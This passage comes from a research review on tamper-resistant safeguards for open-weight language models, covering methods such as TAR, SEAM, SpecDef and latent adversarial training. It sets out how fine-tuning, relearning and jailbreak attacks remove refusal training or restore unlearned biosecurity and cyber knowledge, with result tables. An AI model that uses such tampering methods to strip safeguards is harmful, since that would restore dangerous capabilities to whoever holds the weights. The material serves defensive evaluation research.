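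This first-order shortcut ignores that the attack can shrink changes to the starting weights. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, the attacker's loss is ½(θ − 1)², and the attacker's learning rate is 0.1. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so if the developer moves the starting weight, the weight after 64 steps moves only 0.9⁶⁴ (about 0.1%) as far. The shortcut treats it as moving the full distance. The approximation is therefore poor in directions where the attacker's loss curves steeply, because the attack undoes changes there, and better where the loss is nearly flat. TAR still computes the loss after each simulated attack exactly, so the developer can see whether the updates are working.

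### Why entropy worked better than the attacker's loss

An attacker who fine-tunes a language model lowers its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. MLAC defends against this by maximizing that loss after a simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues wanted the loss to stay high throughout the attack, but when they tried this approach, it rose sharply for the first few steps and then quickly fell, so the defense hardly slowed the attack.

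They got this by maximizing the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only four tokens and the first is correct.

| Probabilities after the attack | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.02 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Maximizing cross-entropy favors the first model, which is confidently wrong, whereas maximizing entropy favors the second, whose predictions contain no information about the answer. Maximizing entropy also rules out the reversed answers that Henderson and colleagues had to guard against.

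It is less clear why the difference lasts through a long attack. Part of the reason may be that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an enormous loss at one step could outweigh low losses at all the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because the early spike appeared even when the researchers capped the loss. The evidence for using entropy comes mainly from the results of the attacks. In one 1,000-step attack on a TAR model, the predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack on LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, took fewer than 20 steps to reach a loss at which the knowledge returned.

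Tamirisa and colleagues used the DPO loss for refusal, so that a model fine-tuned on harmful answers would still prefer refusals. Maximum entropy would be a poor goal here because the model should give a clear answer.

### Results on weapons knowledge

The tests used 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two subjects. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, and each was repeated to give three runs. They differed in their data, optimizer, learning rate and batch size, and some trained low-rank adapters instead of all the weights. The table gives WMDP accuracy before the attacks and the average accuracy after them. General accuracy is accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the one being blocked.

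| Subject and defense | General accuracy | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, none | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% | |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 0.86 |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 0.17 |
| Chemical security, none | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% | |
| Chemical security, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 0.91 |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 0 |
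| Cybersecurity, none | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% | |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 0.75 |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 0.17 |

(The last fraction treats the score of 23.6% as 25%, the chance level.)

TAR did much better than RMU, but it lowered general accuracy by 10.6 points on average, compared with about one point for RMU. A smaller weight on the tamper-resistance loss gave a milder tradeoff for biosecurity, with 62.5% general accuracy and a WMDP score of 39.9% after attack.

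Averages also overstate how well a defense works, because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. TAR was less consistent against attacks that trained adapters and against some learning rates that were not used in its training. An earlier version failed against an attack that combined harmless and harmful text in two phases. Adding a 64-step version of that attack to the simulated attacks lowered the score after the attack from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can therefore fix such weaknesses one at a time, if they find them before an attacker does.

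Removing parts of the method showed what each contributed. With random mapping alone, the biosecurity score rose from 27.3% to 61.6% under attack, so almost all the resistance came from the simulated attacks. Without random mapping, the score was 47.3% before the attacks and 35.5% after. Random mapping, the initial safeguard, therefore mattered for ordinary use but made almost no difference after tampering.

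Simulating longer attacks also helped. As Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the inner loop from 8 to 64 steps, the period in which the attacker made little progress also grew. More computation can therefore increase durability, though 64 steps already required eight large GPUs for a model of this size.

The TAR models could still learn harmless subjects. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biosecurity model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, but raised its biosecurity score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

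### Results on refusal

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to make refusal harder to remove. They fine-tuned each model five times with different settings, each time making ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They then measured how often jailbreak prompts from HarmBench worked.

| Model | MT-Bench before tampering | Attack success before tampering | Attack success after tampering |
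|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Representation rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

Representation rerouting gave the best protection against prompt attacks but the worst after fine-tuning, so robustness to prompts does not predict robustness to fine-tuning. RepNoise, tested on the older Llama-2-7B, also failed, with attacks succeeding 74.5% of the time after tampering.

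TAR's gain over the ordinary model was only 8.6 percentage points, and it came with a large drop in conversational ability. A less capable model may fail to produce a harmful answer for reasons unrelated to refusal, so the gain may not come entirely from more durable safety training. Before any tampering, the TAR model was also about twice as easy to jailbreak as the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest combining TAR with a safeguard like representation rerouting, but did not test the combination.

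### A narrower claim

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues then found that its robustness at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's training data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a bug in the data-shuffling software, which had ignored their random seeds, so the test attacks presented data in orders already used in TAR's training. After they fixed the bug, the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps in five repeated runs and became more variable after that. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, they replaced "thousands of steps" with "hundreds of steps".

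They found a second mistake. The data meant to preserve general ability contained a significant amount of the text that TAR was supposed to make the model forget, so some prompts could still draw out the knowledge. The problem disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained. In later tests by Hossain and colleagues, TAR brought a small improvement but greatly reduced general ability.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR addresses only supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains on written examples, and that it would be expensive to use on larger models. They also report that when TAR keeps the weapons score low under attack, the model's general accuracy is low afterwards too. The attacker is then left with a damaged model, rather than one that works normally except on the blocked subject. This suits a defender who wants attacks to fail, but a user could also ruin their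 model by fine-tuning it on a harmless dataset that happens to include some of the blocked material. The loss of general accuracy also makes the recovery fractions in the table harder to interpret, because a low score after an attack may mean that the model can no longer answer questions of any kind.

### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents a defense designed to cause this kind of damage. The method, SEAM, trains the model so that learning from harmful answers increases its loss on ordinary text. It does this without simulating a whole attack.

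Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size η moves the weights by −η·g_a, which changes the ordinary loss by about −η(g_a · g_b). If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the ordinary loss rises. SEAM therefore adds their cosine similarity to the training loss:

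L = L_unlearn + α·L_refuse + β·cos(g_a, g_b)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker has to train for longer and does more damage to the model. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Minimizing the third requires the gradient of a function of gradients, which would be impractical to compute exactly for a large model. SEAM estimates it by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how g_a and g_b change.

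SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. To test whether the protection extended to new kinds of harm, Wang and colleagues used seven categories of harmful content in SEAM training and attacked the model with the others. The table shows the results for attacks of increasing strength, with harmfulness scored by an automated classifier.

| Attacker's learning rate | Ordinary model, harmfulness | SEAM, harmfulness | Ordinary model, general score | SEAM, general score |
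|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 3.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 11.7% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 26.6% |

Strong attacks destroyed the model's general ability, as intended. The mildest attack, which used the lowest learning rate, worked best. It narrowly succeeded by the standard Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, under which a model is compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%.

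Without the cosine term, attacks no longer reduced general ability, which confirms that this term causes the collapse. The collapse also seems to depend on the attacker using mostly harmful data. When 20% of the attacker's examples were harmful and the rest were ordinary, SEAM's harmfulness rose only to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model, but its general score stayed at 50.8%. It presumably didn't collapse because the ordinary examples repaired the damage as it occurred.

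The cosine term controls the gradients only at the weights where training ends, so the gradients may no longer oppose each other after an attacker has taken many steps. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood a few attacks adapted to it, including one that also trained on harmless tasks. They leave attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities, and tests on very large models, to future work.

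Other methods aim for different results from harmful training. Wang and colleagues' CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to repeat a fixed token afterwards. SDD tries to make the model's answers poor after harmful fine-tuning, and Token Buncher defends against harmful reinforcement learning, which TAR does not cover. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims instead to stop a released model from acquiring a particular capability from new data.

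None of these goals requires removing knowledge from the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) concludes that TAR and SEAM leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in place, and that attacks can still extract it without fine-tuning.

### Resistance as slow learning

Work on the theory of these defenses asks what makes a model slow to learn a task. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, answer this for linear models with the condition number κ, the ratio between the loss's steepest and shallowest curvature. When the curvature differs greatly between directions, a learning rate small enough for the steep ones makes slow progress along the shallow ones. For a bowl-shaped loss with its minimum at θ*, a standard result says that after t steps of gradient descent

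‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²

This guarantees that the squared distance falls to 1% of its starting value within 44 steps when κ = 10, and within about 4,600 steps when κ = 1,000. Zheng and colleagues add terms to pretraining that control κ, so that harmful tasks become hard to learn while the model stays useful for others.

But the formula only sets an upper limit on the remaining distance. If the starting weights differ from the solution only along the steepest direction, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate can reach the solution in one step, no matter how large κ is. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) therefore calls a high condition number necessary but not sufficient for poor optimization.

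*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng et al., 2026) considers three ways to slow an attacker's fine-tuning. A developer could place the model in a region of bad solutions where training gets stuck, but such regions are rare in large networks and some training methods can escape them. The developer could also move the weights far from any harmful solution, but this is difficult because a pretrained model is already close to being able to do most tasks. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss, which forces the attacker to use a smaller learning rate.

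Their method, SpecDef, does this without changing the model's outputs. It greatly enlarges some of the numbers in a few layers and adds further layers that cancel the effect. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. It computes the same thing with a = b = 1 as with a = 0.01 and b = 100. If an attacker trains it to output 2 for an input of 1, using the loss ½(ab − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the output from 1 to 1.21 in the first case and to about 1,001 in the second. To keep training stable in the second case, the attacker would need a learning rate about 500 times smaller, and in a large model the other weights would then barely change.

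Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already undergone unlearning on biosecurity. With a multiplier of 10,000, the model collapsed in every relearning attack, within about 13 steps on average, at all five learning rates they tried. Scores on general tests changed by about one point at most, even with much larger multipliers. Reliably stopping harmful fine-tuning required a multiplier of a million, and smaller multipliers sometimes sped it up. SpecDef slows training on all data, so unlike TAR, it hinders harmless fine-tuning too.

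SpecDef makes a model resist fine-tuning without removing any of its knowledge, since the model computes the same outputs before and after the change. That resistance is limited. Rosati and colleagues prove, under fairly general assumptions about the network, that an attacker who understands such a defense can restore fast training using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. They argue that this applies to any defense that works by slowing convergence, and that stronger guarantees will need a different approach.

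## Relearning as evidence about what remains

Fine-tuning is a way to attack a safeguard, but researchers also use it to measure what unlearning has left in a model. The argument runs as follows:

1. A little fine-tuning restores the ability.
2. So little fine-tuning could not have taught the ability to a model that lacked it.
3. Therefore the model still had the ability.

Testing the model before and after fine-tuning establishes the first premise. The second is much harder to establish, because it fails if the fine-tuning data contain the answers, let the model work them out, or teach it enough about the subject to guess well.

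### When the fine-tuning itself teaches

Many relearning tests train the model on the material it was supposed to forget. *BLADE* (2026) tested eight unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. On a combined score for forgetting and preserved quality, where 1 is perfect, its own method reached 0.970 and the runner-up, PDU, reached 0.828. Both methods did worse after the testers fine-tuned the models on the forget set. This is a weakness if an attacker has the forget set, but it is little evidence of what the models had retained, because the forget set contains the answers.

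*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) has the same problem. It edited a model to remove a memorized secret, then trained the model on that secret. The secret returned within one to three steps, depending on which part of the model the edit had changed, while the unedited model needed two. The paper concludes that "A secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed". This is probably right, but the step counts cover only edited and unedited versions of one model, and a model that had never seen the secret might also learn a single short string very quickly. The better evidence is that a probe of the edited model's activations still detected the memorized secret perfectly.

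A relearning test can teach an image classifier to recognize a class it was never trained on. *Source-Free Class Relearning* applied such tests to models retrained from scratch without one class of images. After one attack, these models recognized the missing class 65.9% of the time on average on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. On TinyImageNet they reached 84.6%, close to the original model's 88.0%.

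In other cases, comparison with a retrained model supports the argument. *From Dormant to Deleted* had classifiers unlearn particular images, then fine-tuned them only on the images they were meant to remember. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A model retrained without those images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning could not have taught the classifiers to recognize them.

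### Testing on facts outside the training data

Deeb and Roger designed a test that does not require a retrained model. They collected facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, where knowing some does not help in guessing the others. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, for example, does not help in dating the release of Pac-Man. They divided the facts into five groups of 157, had the model unlearn all five, fine-tuned it on four and tested it on the fifth.

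If unlearning has only given the model a general tendency to avoid such answers, training on four groups should weaken that tendency for the fifth as well. If the facts are gone, the model should still have to guess about the fifth. The tester can train for as long as necessary, without deciding how much fine-tuning counts as "a little", because no amount of training on the four groups can teach the answers in the fifth.

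This test works only if the facts are independent, and those in existing benchmarks often aren't. WMDP contains near-duplicate questions and groups of questions that test the same skill, so Deeb and Roger reduced its biology and cybersecurity parts from 3,260 questions to 785. They also used questions from unrelated MMLU subjects and the invented birthdays described earlier. They applied unlearning to plain sentences but fine-tuned and tested the models on multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by blocking one wording.

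They tested three methods: RMU, training on random wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the text to be forgotten while lowering it on other text. All three left most of the knowledge from pretraining recoverable, with the recovery rates of at least 88% mentioned earlier. Even when the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on the subjects to be preserved fell to 25%, the model could still regain most of the forgotten dates.

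The invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning, gave a different result. RMU again left them recoverable, but the recovery rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. Guessing among four options gives a rate of at least 25%, so the test detected little remaining information. An early version of the experiment had found the opposite because some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger discovered and corrected this after a reviewer's question.

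Gradient difference apparently removed most of the birthdays when it could change every layer, but only hid them when the layers storing them were frozen. Recently added facts may therefore be easier to erase than facts from pretraining. Benchmarks like TOFU, which also add invented facts shortly before unlearning, would then overestimate how well unlearning works. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind.

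The test can also miss hidden knowledge. If a model blocked each fact in a different place, unblocking some facts would not unblock the others. A high score on the fifth group is strong evidence that knowledge remained, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is gone.

### Relearning from harmless text

An attacker may not have any of the forgotten material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on loosely related text could bring it back. In one experiment, a model had to recover the title of an invented author's book after training on text that never mentioned the title. In another, it had to recover the name "Hermione Granger" after training on Harry Potter excerpts that left it out. Relearning succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often as unlearning continued.

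For weapons knowledge, the researchers generated paragraphs of general information from public articles and made sure that none directly answered a test question. They removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 score the models' free-text answers from 1 to 10. One version of Zephyr-7B scored 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. The table shows the results when unlearning trained only low-rank adapters. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a method related to DPO, lowers the probability of unwanted answers without needing better answers for comparison.

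| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.92 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 | 0.83 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 | 0.85 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 | 0.83 |

These scores may overestimate how much knowledge came back. They measure the relevance and quality of an answer. The unlearned model's answers could be close to gibberish, so some of the gain may come from restored fluency. General articles about a subject could also help a model write a plausible answer.

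Relearning tests are more convincing when they check for exact wording. Hu and colleagues had a model memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it. Fine-tuning the model on generic facts about the characters then made its completions much closer to the original text, sometimes word for word. Such facts are not enough to reconstruct a novel's sentences, so the model must have retained the sentences after unlearning.

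An experiment with lists of common names suggests how relearning can restore text that is missing from the retraining data. The researchers trained a model on lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then had it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the beginning of each list, stopping at "Anthony" so that "Mark" never followed it. The pair returned in all 100 test cases if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23 if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them, so restoring one helped restore the other.

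Relearning does not necessarily work best with text on the same topic. In the BLUR benchmark, text on closer topics restored more, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the benchmark's datasets differed in size, so the models had received different amounts of training. Once the amounts were equal, most of the advantage disappeared. Even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" brought back Harry Potter answers about as well as text about Harry Potter. However, answers were scored by word overlap with the original model's answers, so the scores may partly reflect the return of its usual phrasing.

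Yoon and colleagues then used TOFU to test the effect of sentence structure, with questions that asked for an author's full name. One relearning set contained questions in the same form about other authors. Another contained different questions about the forgotten authors, which could contain the missing names. The first set consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, it quickly restored names, while the second restored none.

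The names seem to have returned because unlearning mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answers. During unlearning, the loss on phrases such as "The full name of the author is" rose more than the loss on the names themselves. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name again. When Yoon and colleagues varied the wording of the questions before unlearning, the two losses rose about equally, and fine-tuning after 50 steps of unlearning restored no names. Varying the wording also reduced the damage to other knowledge, raising the average score on the authors the model was meant to remember from 0.16 to 0.31.

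These results strengthen the argument from relearning, because questions about one author cannot teach a model another author's name. They also show that failing to restore knowledge with one dataset is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. A tester who had used only the questions about the forgotten authors would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer held their names.

The effect of harmless text also depends on the unlearning method. *Beyond Forgetting* found that a few examples related to the forgotten subject fully restored knowledge after unlearning with a method similar to RMU, while unrelated examples did not. Hu and colleagues found that relearning after RMU itself easily restored the model's multiple-choice scores, but they could not get it to complete sentences correctly again.

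### Latent adversarial training for unlearning

When Sheshadri and colleagues applied targeted LAT to unlearning, the perturbation pushed the model toward the material it was supposed to forget. They first tried this on Harry Potter. When the prompt included summaries of the books, unlearning without LAT reduced Llama-2-7B-chat's familiarity score from 0.575 to 0.116, and unlearning with LAT reduced it to 0.039. The MMLU score was 1.7 points lower with LAT than without.

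The main experiment used WMDP and Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent reduced the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%, close to chance. RMU reduced the cybersecurity score from 43.2% to 28.4%, or to 24.4% with LAT. Adding LAT to RMU lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points and the score on AGIEval, another test of general ability, by 2.1.

The researchers then trained each model repeatedly on the same two examples from the forget set. The table gives the best score from several points during that training.

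| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no unlearning or relearning | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0% | 31.0% |

Two documents could hardly contain the answers to a test of up to a thousand questions, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. LAT made relearning harder, but relearning still closed an average of 59.9% of the gap to the original model, compared with 74.7% for the methods without LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues call current unlearning techniques "surprisingly brittle".

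Even this moderate advantage is hard to interpret, because the LAT models scored lower before relearning began. On cybersecurity, relearning raised the score by 6.6 points after RMU, both with and without LAT. On biology, it raised the score by 25.6 points after gradient ascent alone and by 28.5 points after gradient ascent with LAT. In these two comparisons, the LAT model scored lower after relearning only because it had started lower.

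One solution is to compare models that start at the same level. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* saved many versions of its models during unlearning and compared pairs with nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten material. Its method still left less knowledge to recover than the baseline. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) instead compared facts that a model had learned and partly forgotten with control facts, and adjusted statistically for the difference in starting level. The forgotten facts improved more during relearning, even after the adjustment. But the paper claims only to have accounted for measurable differences in the model's behavior before relearning.

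### Eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks

Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using eight methods to remove WMDP biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model during each run and added the released TAR model, for a total of 65 models. Besides the methods already described, they tested ELM, which trains a model to imitate someone who does not know the subject, and PB&J, which removes directions in the activations that matter for the forgotten material but not for other text.

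Five attacks changed only the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, a version of PAIR, a handwritten prompt, and BEAST, which searches for effective text without using gradients. Six others tampered with the model. Two perturbed the input embeddings or inner activations, one deleted the least important weights, and three fine-tuned the model on either Wikipedia text or biology papers. Each attack had to work across all questions, so it could not succeed by forcing a particular answer to each one.

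For each method, the table shows the version that best balances unlearning and general ability. The attack columns give the biology score after the most successful attack of each kind.

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
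| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Tampering restored more than 30 points for every method that left the model reasonably capable. Che and colleagues report that 16 fine-tuning steps or fewer were enough to undo unlearning, though their appendix also lists a few longer runs. For six of the eight methods, a single step on biology papers from outside the hazardous set raised the score by more than 25 points. It is very unlikely that one update on such papers could teach the model so much.

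Only TAR resisted tampering, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its score by more than 10 points. But its MT-Bench score of 1.2 means it could barely hold a conversation. LAT also did worse here than in the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues. RMU with LAT started six points higher than plain RMU and ended seven points higher after tampering. The base model and attacks were different, and each row shows only one version of a model, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the benefit of LAT for unlearning depends on the setup.

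Tampering may also help developers estimate the risk from prompts they have not thought of. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 models as a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute ran and kept hidden from most of the research team. A developer whose model withstands fine-tuning therefore has some reason to expect it to withstand new prompts, although the five exceptions show this is not guaranteed.

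Perturbing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text were less powerful attacks, but their success tended to rise and fall with that of prompt attacks. Including tampering results when predicting the worst prompt attack raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. The predictions did not generalize well to different questions. Tampering success on WMDP was only weakly related to results on the institute's own biology test.

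Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine existing models, eight of which had been trained to refuse. Fine-tuning again usually elicited more harmful behavior than prompts did, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation. All models in both experiments derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so other models may behave differently.

### When relearning is slow

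Slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is gone, even if fast relearning suggests that it remained. A model may relearn slowly because the knowledge is missing, because unlearning damaged the model's ability to learn or answer anything, or because the fine-tuning is unstable. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) reports that tamper-resistant methods often sacrifice stability and performance on harmless tasks, so the last two explanations are plausible.

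Different checks can tell the explanations apart:

| Reason for slow relearning | General ability | Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject | Trying many more fine-tuning settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is missing | Normal | Works normally | Still no faster than for a model that never had the knowledge |
| The model is damaged | Low | Often works poorly | Helps little |
| Fine-tuning is unstable | Normal until fine-tuning begins | May also fail | Can bring the knowledge back quickly |

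*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* checks for damage by testing both the forgotten material and other abilities after relearning. After a single unlearning request, fine-tuning on the forget set usually restored accuracy almost completely. With some methods, accuracy on the forgotten text returned to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally. After many successive requests with aggressive settings, accuracy sometimes stayed low on both the forgotten material and everything else, so the unlearning was irreversible only because it had ruined the model. The paper reports one case of seemingly permanent forgetting that spared other abilities, and describes that outcome as exceptionally hard to achieve.

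Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject would reveal a defense like SpecDef, which slows all training, but not a more selective one like RepNoise. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a RepNoise model with a much wider range of settings and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. The knowledge was still in the RepNoise model, but the first settings an attacker tried might not have revealed it.

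Slow relearning is poor evidence of removal when a method has been optimized to produce it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) optimizes for slow relearning in image classifiers, using the delay as a measure of the risk that forgotten data will return. A long delay is still useful if the aim is to make an attack require more training.

The most informative comparison is with a twin model that had the same training except for the material to be forgotten. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) made such twins by teaching models invented facts, then repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. It found that a model with leftover knowledge may still closely match its twin on questions used in training, so it relies mainly on reworded questions. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proposes extending the comparison to the models' internal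 representations.

Recent methods have come closer to matching models trained without the forgotten data, with varying success. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports slower relearning on TOFU than after gradient ascent, NPO or training the model to say it doesn't know, but its method still fell short of retraining. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting its entries separately. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten material, a model unlearned using NPO with these updates reproduced little more of the original text than the retrained model did.

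The same change also made RMU more resistant. *Spectral Unlearning* suggests that RMU's activations had moved farther from their original positions and so needed more fine-tuning to return. That would be stronger suppression rather than removal. The NPO result is better evidence of removal because the comparison with the twin accounts for what the fine-tuning could teach. But training a twin is usually practical only when researchers added the facts by fine-tuning, and the birthday experiment suggests that such facts are easier to remove than knowledge acquired in pretraining.

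## Independent tests of how long the safeguards last

Most of the evidence for durable safeguards comes from the people who designed them. They know which attacks they trained against, and finding a new attack that works can only hurt their results, while outside testers benefit from finding one. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues summarize, papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

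### The same attacks, repeated

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues published an outside test of RepNoise and TAR. They attacked the model files that the developers had released, so errors in reproducing the methods could not explain a failure. They first reran attacks from the original papers with the developers' code, five times each, changing only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled differently for each run. The RepNoise code had kept the examples in a fixed order, and a bug in the TAR code had much the same effect.

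The developers' published results for RepNoise fell within the range of these repeated runs. But at the two highest of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat became under the same attack.

The tests of TAR used three attacks of 1,000 steps each, with five runs per attack. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP biology score to about 45%. Those results also fell within the range of the repeated runs, but the highest score for each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's score of about 70%.

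Repeating an attack helps the attacker, who can keep the best result. If an attack works in one run out of five, a tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defense hold. An attacker who runs it five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once, and ten runs raise this to 89%.

In the first evaluation of TAR for biosecurity, 20 of the 28 attacks fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two attacks trained low-rank adapters, and these largely broke the defense but had little effect on the reported average.

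### Software, question format and side effects

Qi and colleagues then replaced the developers' training programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, keeping the model, data and main settings the same. The attacks on both RepNoise and TAR became more consistent, and those on RepNoise left the model as harmful as the undefended one. The programs differed in small ways, such as which parts of each example counted toward the loss, and the developers had no particular reason to think these differences would matter.

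Measured unlearning also depended on how the testers asked the questions. The usual WMDP test presents a question without chat formatting and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. On this test, the first TAR model released scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama-3's standard chat format, which led the model to answer in free text. GPT-4o and human readers then identified the option it had chosen. Accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

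This weakness came from contaminated retain data, which Tamirisa and colleagues later cleaned. Their second release no longer had the weakness, but it was worse at ordinary biology. When Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", the second release often gave garbled answers. The average perplexity of the answers, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first release and 16.4 for the second. The contaminating text was largely about biology, so it had probably helped to preserve harmless biology knowledge along with the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove.

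A wider set of tests showed more damage:

| Test | Undefended | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (compliance with harmful requests) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

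MMLU, the main measure of general ability in the original evaluation, was among the least affected. A model that can no longer write a coherent solution can still do fairly well on multiple-choice questions by giving the right letter a high probability. The last row shows that TAR, which was meant to block weapons knowledge, also made the model more willing to comply with other harmful requests, perhaps because the extra training had weakened its original refusal training.

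### Why fine-tuning sometimes failed

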